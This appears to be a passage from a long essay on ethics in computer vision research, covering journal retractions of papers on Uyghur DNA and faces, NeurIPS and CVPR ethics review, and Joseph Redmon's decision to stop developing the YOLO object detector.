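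Springer's statements addressed only this paper, not the coalition's wider demands. Chelsea Barabas, who helped write the letter, told MIT Technology Review that race science keeps returning "because publishers publish it". She had a point, since another Springer Nature journal had published a study earlier in 2020 that tried to detect criminal tendencies from photographs of faces. Its two authors later retracted it because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. The retraction notice does not address whether criminal tendencies can be detected from faces.

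The two disputes also show the limits of reviewing papers only for errors. The Harrisburg program would do harm largely because it didn't work, so a good reviewer had a scientific reason to reject the paper. But a program that picks out Uyghurs does more harm the better it works, so reviewers who look only for errors will tend to let that kind of paper through.

### Which reasons publishers accept

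Moreau had meanwhile begun challenging a larger body of work on the genetics of minorities in China. Police can use such studies to match DNA samples or infer a person's ancestry. By 2020 he had a dossier of about 80 papers. He told Retraction Watch (2020) that more than 100 articles on Tibetans and Muslim minorities had at least one author from the Chinese police, the judiciary or a related institution. He calculated that researchers had studied Uyghurs 30 times as intensively as Han Chinese, relative to population.

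Springer Nature began reviewing its ethics policy in late 2019, after The New York Times reported on the DNA research, according to Undark's *Science and Surveillance*. By August 2020 it had strengthened its guidance to editors on vulnerable groups, posted notices of investigation on 28 papers and retracted one. Three of the retracted paper's authors belonged to a Xinjiang police bureau under US sanctions, but Springer Nature retracted it because the corresponding author admitted that no ethics committee had approved the study, contrary to the paper's ethics statement.

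Later retractions also concerned consent. The editors of *Human Genetics* cited doubts about consent when they withdrew a paper on Uyghur DNA in December 2021. Moreau welcomed the decision, but told The Intercept (2021) that consent was not the only issue and that journals should also refuse "research clearly linked to serious harm". In early 2024 a Wiley journal, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, retracted 18 papers that he had flagged. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the journal had found inconsistencies between the consent documents and the research. One month later, Wiley corrected its notice on the Dalian paper but did not retract the paper, although the consent form for that study had not mentioned ethnicity either.

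The clearest case of a journal answering a complaint about repression with a procedural finding is from 2023. *BMC Public Health*, a Springer Nature journal, had published a survey of 1,019 Uyghurs in a part of Xinjiang run by a paramilitary organisation under international sanctions. The survey found that they had fewer problems with depression and anxiety than people in another Chinese province. In *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*, Szadziewski and Greve (2023) describe their complaint on behalf of the Uyghur Human Rights Project. They argued that people living under mass detention could not freely consent or answer honestly. Four months later the journal retracted the paper on the ground that recruitment had started before ethics approval. By that standard, the late approval letter from Dalian would have been enough to retract the Wiley paper.

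Editors have good reason to prefer such findings. They can ask for an approval letter and check its date, which leaves an author little to dispute. To retract a paper because police might use it, they would need to predict what a foreign government will do and defend that prediction against the authors, perhaps in court. Szadziewski and Greve proposed making part of that judgement routine. Editors would check, for instance, whether the authors' institutions are under human rights sanctions and whether United Nations reports cast doubt on claims of free consent. Checking for sanctions is about as mechanical as checking a date, and it would have flagged the paper from the Xinjiang police bureau if editors had repeated the check after publication.

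Publishers have, if anything, become more willing to act on concerns about consent and validity. By late 2025 Springer Nature had begun retracting 38 works that used a collection of more than 2,900 children's faces to train programs to recognise autism. A retired engineer had downloaded the pictures from websites about autism. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that the publisher objected both to the lack of consent and to the data, since nobody could confirm which children were autistic. Springer Nature also searched its own catalogue for further cases and alerted other publishers. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited the collection, 25 of them in IEEE journals.

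In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* described more than a dozen papers that appear to rely on fingerprint images with no record of the owners' blood types, which again raises a question of validity.

Springer Nature has upheld the norm that research on people needs consent and approval, applying it to dozens of its own publications even though this did some damage to its reputation. Wiley has applied the norm less consistently, as the Dalian paper shows. Neither publisher was ever subject to a comparable norm about the foreseeable uses of research.

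### Would refusing papers curtail science?

Some researchers think there should be no such norm. Anil Jain of Michigan State University, one of the best-known figures in biometrics, warned in 2020 against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange". He had sat on the advisory board of a Chinese biometrics conference held in Xinjiang's capital in 2018, where researchers from China's Ministry of Public Security presented work on securing police iris scans. Springer Nature, which published the proceedings, defended the conference as a place for open discussion of all research.

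This objection rests on more than self-interest. A rule against research that might serve repression could easily become a rule against Chinese researchers, most of whom have nothing to do with Xinjiang. Moreau came close to this when he told IPVM that "we should block certain types of research from China". Openness also helped the critics. Keyes found the ethnicity papers because journals had published them, and Moreau could count police authors because they had signed their names. If journals had rejected this work, some of it would probably have continued where critics could not see it.

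Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, replied that some researchers still believe concerns about applications don't apply to them. Moreau is harsher and calls the idea that technology is neutral a form of moral disengagement. Neither reply fully addresses the worry about the exchange of ideas. A better answer is that journals already reject most submissions on grounds of quality and interest, and few people consider this censorship. Researchers can still post a rejected paper online. The journal withholds its endorsement, which helps researchers win jobs and grants. The coalition feared that this endorsement would make bad science look respectable.

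*Nature* tried to find out in 2020 where the field as a whole stood, by surveying 480 researchers who worked on face recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* gives the main results:

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Biometric research on vulnerable groups is or may be unethical | 71% |
| Such research is acceptable if the subjects consent | about 25% |
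| Ethics boards should approve face recognition research | just under 50% |
| People in face datasets should give specific informed consent | 40% |
| Governments should ban real-time mass surveillance by face recognition | over 40% |
| Nobody should study sensitive traits such as ethnicity from faces | about 15% |

Most respondents thus doubted that consent is enough to make research on groups such as the Uyghurs ethical, a view closer to Moreau's than to the publishers'. But few wanted to rule out a whole subject of research. To prevent unethical studies, a slight majority favoured peer review that covers ethics, and over 40% wanted journals to be more diligent and to retract more papers.

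The sample limits what can be concluded from these figures. Two-thirds of the respondents came from Europe and North America, so the survey provides little evidence about opinion in China, where researchers did much of the disputed work. People troubled by the ethics of the field may also have been more inclined to answer. Respondents had nothing to lose by giving an opinion in the survey. Dave Churchill, a computer scientist in Canada, observed in 2019 that colleagues kept quiet about Xinjiang because they could lose citations and invitations and would achieve little by speaking out.

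One journal has since adopted a rule that avoids most of Jain's objection. In 2023, a year before its 18 retractions, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* announced that it would no longer consider studies involving forensic genetic analysis. The rule applies to authors from every country, and an editor can enforce it without asking for a consent form or predicting what a police force will do. It also does little harm to the journal, which can fill its pages without forensic work, or to researchers, who can submit to forensic journals instead. A computer vision journal could exclude the classification of faces by ethnicity in the same way. Judging by the Dalian team's own findings, it would lose little that is useful for general face recognition.

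## Ethics review at NeurIPS and CVPR

Computer vision researchers present much of their best work at conferences, so a journal that refused papers on ethnicity classification would affect only part of the field. Acceptance at a leading conference is an endorsement much like a journal's, so the organisers could in principle ask a good deal of authors. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring all authors to discuss how their work might affect society, and recruited specialists to assess papers that raised ethical concerns. CVPR, the leading vision conference, followed in 2022 with less demanding rules.

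### From a flag to a decision

Ethics review supplements ordinary peer review, in which several researchers judge a paper's technical merit and an area chair weighs their reports. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) describes how it worked that year. A technical reviewer who saw an ethical problem ticked a box on the review form and chose the type of concern from a list that included privacy, discrimination and harmful applications. Software then assigned the paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise from a pool of 105. They wrote assessments, to which the paper's authors and technical reviewers could reply.

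The process usually ended with advice to the authors. If the ethics reviewers raised a serious concern, the ethics review chairs and the programme chairs, who run the selection of papers, decided whether to accept the paper, accept it on conditions or reject it.

NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers whether the flagged concern is valid, whether the paper raises others, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. The authors don't have to remove the risk completely.

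An institutional review board mostly considers how a study will affect its participants. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst et al., 2021) points out that NeurIPS review covers much more, including future uses of the research, but happens only once the research is finished. By then the organisers can ask for a warning, a different dataset or limits on who gets the code, but they can't prevent anyone from developing the method.

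### The broader impact statement

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required authors to add a section on the good and bad effects their work might have on society. Those with very theoretical papers could write that this did not apply. The announcement divided researchers. During the debate, Joseph Redmon, who had created a widely used object detector, said he had stopped doing computer vision research.

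*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that the organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but that their call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible, since a paper can be harmful however well its authors discuss the harm, but authors could easily have missed the distinction. About 9% of submissions had no impact statement, although every accepted paper needed one in its final version.

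Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, quotes the programme chairs on the results. In that first year, the ethics reviewers saw only the 13 papers that had both a flag and strong technical reviews. The chairs rejected four because of ethical considerations and accepted seven on conditions. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the conditions were to revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. The conference had received over 9,400 submissions, so it rejected roughly one in 2,400 on ethical grounds.

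The statements were public, and *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers. Authors effectively opted out in about 10% of the papers, some with the words "Not applicable". The average statement was 169 words long, or about one paragraph.

Computer vision researchers wrote statements averaging 166 words, slightly shorter than the average for the whole conference, even though much of their work concerns images of people. Health researchers averaged 265 words. Language researchers averaged 223, excluding OpenAI's 4,337-word statement for its paper on the language model GPT-3, which was the longest of all.

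The word "surveillance" occurs 79 times in the collection, compared with 238 times for "medical" and 403 for "privacy". So at most 79 statements, or about 4%, contain the word. Some authors may have discussed surveillance as a privacy issue, and many of the papers were too theoretical for the subject to come up. Still, surveillance received little attention for one of the best-known harmful uses of the field's work.

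Authors also wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative", which they admit is a crude measure. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that some focused heavily on benefits. Both studies cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement.

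Authors had little reason to spend longer. The organisers set no standard for the statements, and an author who described a serious danger gave reviewers a reason to flag the paper. Many may also not have known what to write. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when applying for a grant. None of the researchers addressed future effects on society, and those interviewed said they had felt out of their depth.

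NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. When NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist in its place, the chairs praised the statements as a big step forward but said that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Among many questions about good scientific practice, the checklist includes one on whether authors have discussed possible negative effects on society. The organisers also supplied more guidance in new ethics guidelines, where NeurIPS (2021) asked authors to consider whether their data identified people or encoded bias.

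After NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement, authors had less reason to write at length about harm. Impact statements had not counted towards the page limit, but any discussion of harm now did. NeurIPS allowed an extra page, but authors could also use it for more results. The discussion could appear anywhere in a paper, which made it harder for outsiders to check what authors had written. The broader norm that authors should discuss the harm their work might do had also weakened.

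### What reviewers missed

The ethics review grew in 2021, when ethics reviewers began assessing every flagged paper, including those the conference would probably reject anyway. That year technical reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected another on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. A separate track for datasets joined the process late, and its organisers rejected one more paper, partly for ethical reasons.

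The small number of rejections is less reassuring because reviewers often disagreed about which papers to flag. In a NeurIPS experiment, two independent committees reviewed each of 882 papers. The first committees flagged 23 papers and the second flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both, about 7% of the 42 flagged in total.

If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and an overlap of three or more would have occurred only about 2% of the time. The reviewers were therefore probably responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time, so whether a paper reached the ethics reviewers depended mostly on who read it.

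Mistaken flags explain part of the mismatch. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented, and others because they suspected plagiarism, which the programme chairs were supposed to handle. Of the 202 papers that received two ethics reviews, the percentages in the retrospective imply that both ethics reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 71, disagreed on about 52, and both saw an issue in about 79. If a third of the flags in the experiment were mistaken, each committee would have found about 15 genuine problems. With three in common, each would still have missed four-fifths of those the other found.

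The ethics reviewers agreed on whether a paper had an ethical issue about 74% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The main weakness was the earlier step, in which technical reviewers with little guidance decided which papers the ethics reviewers would see.

Late in the process, the programme chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged. Some were about surveillance or generating faces and voices. Others used withdrawn datasets, and Bengio and colleagues list the Duke footage, Microsoft's celebrity faces and Tiny Images among those that still appeared in submissions. Reviewers needed no ethical expertise to spot these datasets, but they did need to know that the creators had withdrawn them, and Duke and Microsoft had done little to tell anyone.

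The 2022 organisers gave authors and reviewers a list of withdrawn datasets. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022) that the ethics chairs also repeated the keyword search, using terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", and again found papers with clear problems that reviewers had not flagged. Mistaken flags also remained common. In the main track, 115 papers had a flag but no stated type of concern, and the chairs found no apparent problem in 103 of them.

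| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Outcome reported by the chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 9,400 | 13, counting only those with strong technical reviews | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | rejection or conditions recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | no figures on rejections |

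The 2023 ethics chairs, who reported the flag counts for 2022 and 2023, took the lower rate of flags as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously (NeurIPS, 2023). This is doubtful for the main track, because the 2023 form required reviewers to name a concern, whereas in 2022 they had flagged 80 main-track papers without naming one. Excluding those 80 papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. The rate among dataset papers fell from 25% to 11%, which is better evidence of improvement. But two committees agreed so poorly in 2021 that a change in the number of flags is weak evidence of a change in the papers' content.

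### Educational, not prohibitive

Bengio and colleagues write that ethics reviews at this early stage are "educational, not prohibitive", and should make authors think about their work. They would therefore object to judging the process by its rejections. They sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if its technical reviews were poor, because they wanted the process to educate. NeurIPS still takes this position. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, it describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive and leaves acceptance decisions entirely to the main review. The organisers may still reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics. When they have done so, they have given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

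Some authors made significant improvements to their papers and told the organisers that the ethics reviews had helped them. Luccioni and colleagues add that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford have set up their own ethics reviews, citing NeurIPS as an impetus. Those reviews affect whether a project is approved, so they can catch problems while researchers can still change course. This is probably the strongest point in favour of the educational approach, because it addresses the objection that conference review comes too late.

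Ethics advice worked less well when acceptance did not depend on it. Authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews in 2021, or 31%. Some had little reason to respond, since many reviews found no problem and many papers were heading for rejection anyway. But all eight conditionally accepted papers satisfied the chairs. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* describes a similar result at a 2021 language processing conference, where only one of seven conditionally accepted papers was eventually rejected. Across both conferences, 14 of 15 such papers were accepted. Ethics review seems to have taught authors most effectively when chairs were also prepared to reject papers that did not make the required changes.

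The technical reviewers had learned little by the following year, when the chairs had to search for the same subjects again. Teaching them has since become harder because the organisers need many reviewers each year who are new to the conference. Submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In 2025 NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 technical reviewers.

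Even an ethics review meant to educate authors may have kept some papers out. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. The flags may have put reviewers off or discouraged authors. But some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them, so the flagged papers may have been weaker.

A harder problem for anyone who hopes for restraint is that NeurIPS mostly taught researchers to disclose the risks of their work, rather than to forgo any of it. In many cases the ethics reviewers only asked them to discuss an issue in the paper. A team with a better method for tracking people could often satisfy such a request by adding a paragraph about surveillance, then publish the method unchanged. Some ethics reviewers did ask for more, such as a different dataset or limits on distributing the code,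 and a team that agreed would have given something up.

Readers don't always benefit from the disclosure either. NeurIPS does not publicly mark the submissions it flags, and in 2026 authors can decide whether to publish the ethics review of an accepted paper. The organisers of a 2015 conference on computer networks were more open. They had accepted an internet censorship study in which researchers had used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to test which websites were blocked. Prunkl and colleagues recount that, after long debate, the organisers published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy.

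NeurIPS has become stricter about documentation. Researchers who submit a dataset in 2026 must attach standardised information about its responsible use, according to an announcement reposted by Feedbagel, a site that collects blog posts.

### CVPR's missing policy

CVPR first addressed these questions formally in its ethics guidelines for 2022, which the organisers adapted from those of NeurIPS. The guidelines list possible harms for authors to consider, including surveillance, criminal profiling and predicting someone's immigration status. If a harmful application is incidental to a method, CVPR advises authors to replace it, and gives what it calls an extreme example of switching from classifying people's ethnicity to classifying birds. If the application is inseparable from the contribution, as it would be for the Dalian study, CVPR advises authors to ask whether the merits outweigh the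 harms.

CVPR reviewers, like those at NeurIPS, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In 2022 an ombudsperson looked at the flags and advised the programme chairs. By 2024, CVPR had given this task to an ethics committee. The chairs can reject a paper with grave ethical problems, but expect to do so only in exceptional circumstances.

CVPR did not require authors to discuss possible harms. In its reviewer guidelines for the 2022 conference, CVPR (2021) admitted that its community had paid less attention to the subject than other AI communities had, and said it wanted to raise awareness "without introducing a formal policy (yet)". It told reviewers to give authors credit for a meaningful discussion, but not to reject a paper solely for lacking one. CVPR's 2026 guidelines repeat this passage almost word for word, including the "(yet)", as do the 2026 author instructions from ECCV, the European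 Conference on Computer Vision.

CVPR's author instructions are slightly firmer. Authors whose work could do significant harm should discuss that harm and suggest ways to reduce it. But an author who ignores this runs little risk, because reviewers can't reject the paper for that reason alone. The norm has not eroded, since CVPR never promised more. It is still a recommendation, which the organisers once presented as a first step.

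CVPR has become strict in other matters. Under its 2026 rules, the programme chairs can reject every paper co-authored by a reviewer who submits a late or highly irresponsible review. The organisers also warn the co-authors, who could lose those papers too, and plan to share records of reviewers' performance with other conferences. ECCV has the same penalty for irresponsible reviews. It also removes a paper from its proceedings if the authors entered it as a dataset contribution and then fail to release the data on time. Authors do not lose a paper at either conference for failing to discuss how others might use their data.

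The difference probably has two causes. First, late and careless reviews hurt the conference itself, and its organisers feel the damage at once. In the 2026 programme, the CVPR chairs give the dramatic rise in submissions as the reason for their measures, and when NeurIPS announced its own reviewing reforms in 2025, it warned that such reviews threatened its long-term sustainability. Second, the people tracked by a surveillance system have no comparable way to put pressure on a conference.

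The second reason is that a missed deadline, like a missing approval letter, is easy to prove. Harm is much harder to trace, as CVPR acknowledges in its guidelines, because most papers describe general-purpose methods and real-world effects often come from many papers together.

That is a good reason not to reject papers over predicted harm, but it doesn't explain why CVPR asks authors for so little information. For 2026, the conference piloted a compulsory form on computing resources. The required parts take about five minutes and mostly cover the hardware authors used. Reviewers don't see the answers, which have no effect on acceptance.

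CVPR could collect facts about surveillance in the same way, for example by asking whether a method identifies or tracks people and who paid for the work. The NeurIPS statements suggest that a compulsory essay would produce mostly short, optimistic paragraphs. Short factual answers would be easier to check and count, and would give the field a record that Kalluri and colleagues had to reconstruct from papers and patents.

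### The rule on withdrawn datasets

CVPR's most concrete restriction concerns datasets that their creators have withdrawn. In November 2021 the organisers added advice for reviewers of papers that use such datasets, naming DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M as examples. Using the data is not in itself a reason to reject a paper, but reviewers should flag it and look closely at the authors' explanation, including whether there was really no alternative. If the paper can stand without those experiments, reviewers can advise the authors to remove them.

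Authors should generally avoid withdrawn data. They may use it if they see no other way to make a fair comparison, but they must explain the need in detail. The ethics guidelines are blunter about DukeMTMC-ReID, which "should not be used in CVPR submissions", so authors could reasonably wonder which rule applies.

The organisers also forbade reviewers and area chairs to require comparisons on withdrawn data. The rule addresses the pressure to compare new methods with older ones, which had been one of the main reasons researchers kept using the Duke images.

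The rule still applied at CVPR 2026, in a stricter form. Until the 2025 conference, reviewers could require such a comparison after detailed consultation with the programme chairs, the diversity chairs or an ombudsperson. The 2026 guidelines for authors and reviewers no longer mention this exception.

The rule has two gaps. It covers datasets but does not mention models that others trained on them, although much of the later use of MS-Celeb-1M came through such models. It also relies on reviewers to notice withdrawn datasets, and many at NeurIPS did not. Automatically searching submissions for dataset names, as Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2021, would help catch them.

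This norm has grown stronger on paper since 2021, while CVPR's advice on societal harm has hardly changed. Researchers who follow the norm give up comparisons that would make their results easier to judge. CVPR's guidelines don't report how many authors still use the data or how often reviewers challenge them, so they don't show whether the norm has held in practice.

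## Joseph Redmon's refusal to continue YOLO

NeurIPS and CVPR asked authors to describe possible harms, but seldom to give up any research. Before they did, Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, had stopped developing YOLO, a program he created for finding objects in images, because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. YOLO is one of the most widely used programs of its kind, and other developers have kept improving it since, so his decision is a good test of what one person's refusal can achieve.

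### How YOLO finds objects

YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once". Many earlier detectors worked in two stages, first picking out regions of a picture that might contain an object and then classifying each region. YOLO does both at once by passing the whole picture through a neural network a single time.

Redmon and Farhadi describe in *YOLOv3* (2018) how the third version detects objects. The network divides the picture into a grid of cells at three levels of detail to find both large and small objects. For each cell it predicts three boxes. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, one score for whether it contains any object, and 80 scores for particular kinds of object, such as a person or a dog. That makes 3 × (4 + 1 + 80) = 255 numbers per cell. The program then discards boxes with low scores, and where several boxes surround the same object it keeps the highest-scoring one.

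On a graphics card of the time, YOLOv3 could process a small image in 22 milliseconds, or about 45 images a second, which is fast enough for live video. A larger image took 51 milliseconds, compared with 198 for RetinaNet, a rival that was about as accurate on an older, more lenient measure. YOLOv3 did worse on a stricter measure because the boxes it drew around objects often fitted loosely. This hardly matters for surveillance, since a loose box is enough to count people or follow one of them.

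The boxes are useful to armies as well as shops and police, because they can keep a drone's camera on a target. YOLO was also free and ran on cheap hardware. Jack Clark wrote in *NATO designs a cyber-defense AI*, a 2018 issue of his newsletter, that it let hobbyists run a nearly state-of-the-art detector on a phone or a small chip with a webcam. He wrote that bad actors would use it too because it was so broadly useful.

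### From a sarcastic paper to a public statement

Redmon and his supervisor, Ali Farhadi, wrote the YOLOv3 paper as a technical report full of jokes. In the closing section, they asked what people were going to do with these detectors. They joked that because many of the researchers worked at Google and Facebook, the technology was at least "in good hands" and would not be used to harvest and sell personal data, then pretended to learn that it would be used for exactly that. They were equally sarcastic about the military, another large funder of vision research. A footnote discloses funding from the US Office of Naval Research and Google.

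At the end of the section, Redmon and Farhadi hoped that most people would use computer vision for harmless purposes, such as counting zebras in a national park. But they wrote that researchers have a responsibility "to at least consider the harm our work might be doing" and to look for ways to reduce it, though they still put all their code online.

According to *Code No Evil*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Redmon said in a 2018 TEDx talk that he had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army used his algorithms to help drones track targets.

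Redmon made his decision public on 20 February 2020, during the argument about the new NeurIPS impact statements. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* recounts the exchange on Twitter. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested that writing such a statement might make authors reconsider submitting a paper. Roger Grosse, a professor at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back for this reason. Redmon offered his own case: "I stopped doing CV research because I saw the impact my work was having." He wrote that he had loved the work but could no longer ignore the military applications and the privacy concerns.

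Grosse argued that predicting the effects of AI is difficult and that specialists should do it. Redmon called this a really bad argument. He also said he felt some humiliation at having once believed that research is morally good no matter the subject.

By then he had changed fields. His last version of YOLO dates from April 2018, and when he made the statement he was working in his university's programming languages laboratory.

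Reports differ on how much of computer vision Redmon was condemning when he spoke of "almost no upside and enormous downside risk". *Code No Evil* applies the remark to the whole field. Synced connects it to face recognition, which fits better with his later return to other kinds of vision research.

### Eleven more versions

A fourth version appeared in April 2020, two months after Redmon's statement. In *YOLOv4*, Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020) built on his code and kept the part of YOLOv3 that predicts the boxes. On COCO, the standard benchmark for detectors, they raised the accuracy score from 33.0 to 43.5 and speed from 20 to 23 images a second on the same generation of graphics cards. They were pleased that anyone with one ordinary graphics card could train it, because this made "its broad use possible", and they did not discuss misuse.

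YOLOv4 came out two months after Redmon's statement, too soon to have been a response to it. The team had run a long series of experiments, and it thanked the developer Glenn Jocher for ideas from his adaptation of YOLOv3. So others were improving Redmon's work before most of them could have known he had stopped.

Hidayatullah and Tubagus (2026), in *YOLO26*, list 14 numbered versions up to January 2026. Redmon worked on the first three, and the other eleven came from several teams:

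| Developers | Versions |
|---|---|
| Ultralytics, Jocher's company | YOLOv5 (2020), YOLOv8 (2023), YOLO11 (2024), YOLO26 (2026) |
| Chien-Yao Wang and various colleagues | YOLOv4 (2020), YOLOv7 (2022), YOLOv9 (2024) |
| Meituan, a Chinese delivery company | YOLOv6 (2022) |
| Other research teams | YOLOv10 (2024), YOLOv12 (2025), YOLOv13 (2025) |

The detectors have also become much more accurate. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Kalfaoglu, 2026) gives a COCO score of 57.5 for the largest model. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), a survey updated in September 2026, reports preliminary scores of about 60 for YOLO27, which Ultralytics still describes as unreleased. Ultralytics counts more than 358 million downloads of its software and 4.6 billion uses a day, according to IT Business Net's *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (2026). The company does not say how many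 of those uses involve watching people.

Some researchers now treat surveillance as an ordinary application of YOLO. Sapkota and Karkee list surveillance alongside robotics, agriculture and manufacturing. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026), a review of detectors, describes one version of YOLO as ideal for surveillance, robotics and autonomous driving.

### Redmon's return to computer vision

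Redmon's website describes him as a research scientist at Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, where he works on machine learning for the environment. His team builds OlmoEarth, a family of models that analyse observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. The team's paper appeared at CVPR 2026 and is the first publication he lists since 2018.

OlmoEarth is computer vision, so Redmon's 2020 statement that he had stopped doing computer vision research no longer describes what he does. But he did not promise then that he would never return. He has stayed away from YOLO for more than eight years, giving up work he loved and a leading part in a project on which Ultralytics has since built a business.

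Redmon now builds software that interprets pictures of the ground. Armies also want such software, so the technique is not harmless in itself, but he is building it for different users. In 2020 some of his critics suggested that he work only in a safer area such as medical imaging, and his present work comes close to that.

### What one refusal can achieve

The usual objection to refusing is that somebody else will do the work. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* predicted in 2020 that Redmon's departure would not hold back research, and the eleven later versions support this. Anyone who wanted a better detector for a camera network soon had several to choose from, though nobody can know what a fourth version by Redmon would have added or how much his absence slowed the field.

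By Synced's account, Redmon thought that nobody would develop face recognition if enough researchers considered its risks. YOLO's history suggests that "enough" would have to mean nearly everyone capable of the work. If Meituan had also refused, customers could still have turned to Ultralytics or Wang's team.

Other critics thought Redmon should have stayed because the field needed people like him. Kevin Zakka, then a master's student at Stanford, argued that Redmon could have used his standing to raise awareness. The Batch's editors suspected that leaving might be less effective than shaping the field from within. Some evidence supports this view. Redmon and Farhadi raised the question of harm in the third YOLO paper, and their successors dropped it in the fourth.

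However, Redmon had already tried warning people while working in the field. His paper and talk reached a large audience, but the next team still welcomed broad use without discussing harm. He might have attached conditions to a fourth version, but most of the models trained on Microsoft's celebrity face dataset were released without that dataset's conditions, and a competitor could have offered a detector without any. To keep his influence as YOLO's creator, he would also have had to keep improving it for everyone, including the army whose use of it had horrified him.

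A person may also refuse in order to avoid taking part in harm. The argument that others would do the work anyway does not defeat this reason, because people are responsible for what they do even when others would have done the same. The work Redmon had already released is a stronger objection. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review of the series, described YOLOv3 as still the most popular version six years after its release. Redmon maintains Darknet, the software on which it runs, and his page on the detector, *YOLO*, still explains how to use it on photographs and a webcam. He stopped adding to the technology but did not withdraw it. Taking the page down would probably have had little effect, because other people already had copies, as they did of the withdrawn face datasets.

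Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, doubt that AI researchers can avoid being implicated in injustice by refusing individually. They borrow the term "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg, who uses it for people who contribute to an unjust system or benefit from it without controlling it. They argue that this describes AI researchers, even those who never work on a weapon, because armies and large technology companies fund much of the field and use its results. They still recommend refusing military money, which frees a researcher from the direct influence of military aims, but only as one step among several, including forming unions and joining protests like those of Google's staff against a military drone contract.

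Finally, a refusal can influence other people. Redmon's statement gave the NeurIPS debate a concrete example, and the technology press reported it widely. It did not lead to the impact statements, which NeurIPS had already announced, and it did not quickly lead conferences to take up military use. Almost six years later, the organisers of the AI for Peace Workshop (2025) wrote that the main machine learning conferences still had no formal space for researchers to discuss the weaponization of their work.

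That workshop took place in April 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and the AI for Peace Workshop programme lists Redmon as the opening speaker. He drew on his thinking since giving up YOLO. *AI for Peace*, by Garcia, Impett and colleagues, lists the workshop again for NeurIPS 2026. Redmon therefore still had a public voice after leaving, and his refusal may be part of why people want to hear him. It is much harder to show that anyone else stopped their research because he did.

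### Refusals without a record

Other vision researchers may have turned down military grants, joint projects or requests to review papers on surveillance. Such decisions are hard to trace because, unlike the use of a dataset, they are not recorded in papers. Even Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who urge their colleagues to refuse military collaborations, take their examples from campaigns by employees and name no vision researcher who refused alone. Redmon's case is on record because he announced it to a large audience and YOLO was famous enough for journalists to care.

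Researchers may also keep a refusal quiet to protect themselves, much as some avoided speaking about Xinjiang for fear of losing citations and invitations. Refusing also means giving up more potential funding than before. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite figures showing that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI spending rose sixteen-fold between 2022 and 2023, to $4.3 billion, or 95% of all federal AI funding. Much of that money goes to things other than university research, but military research budgets are also growing in Canada and the European Union.

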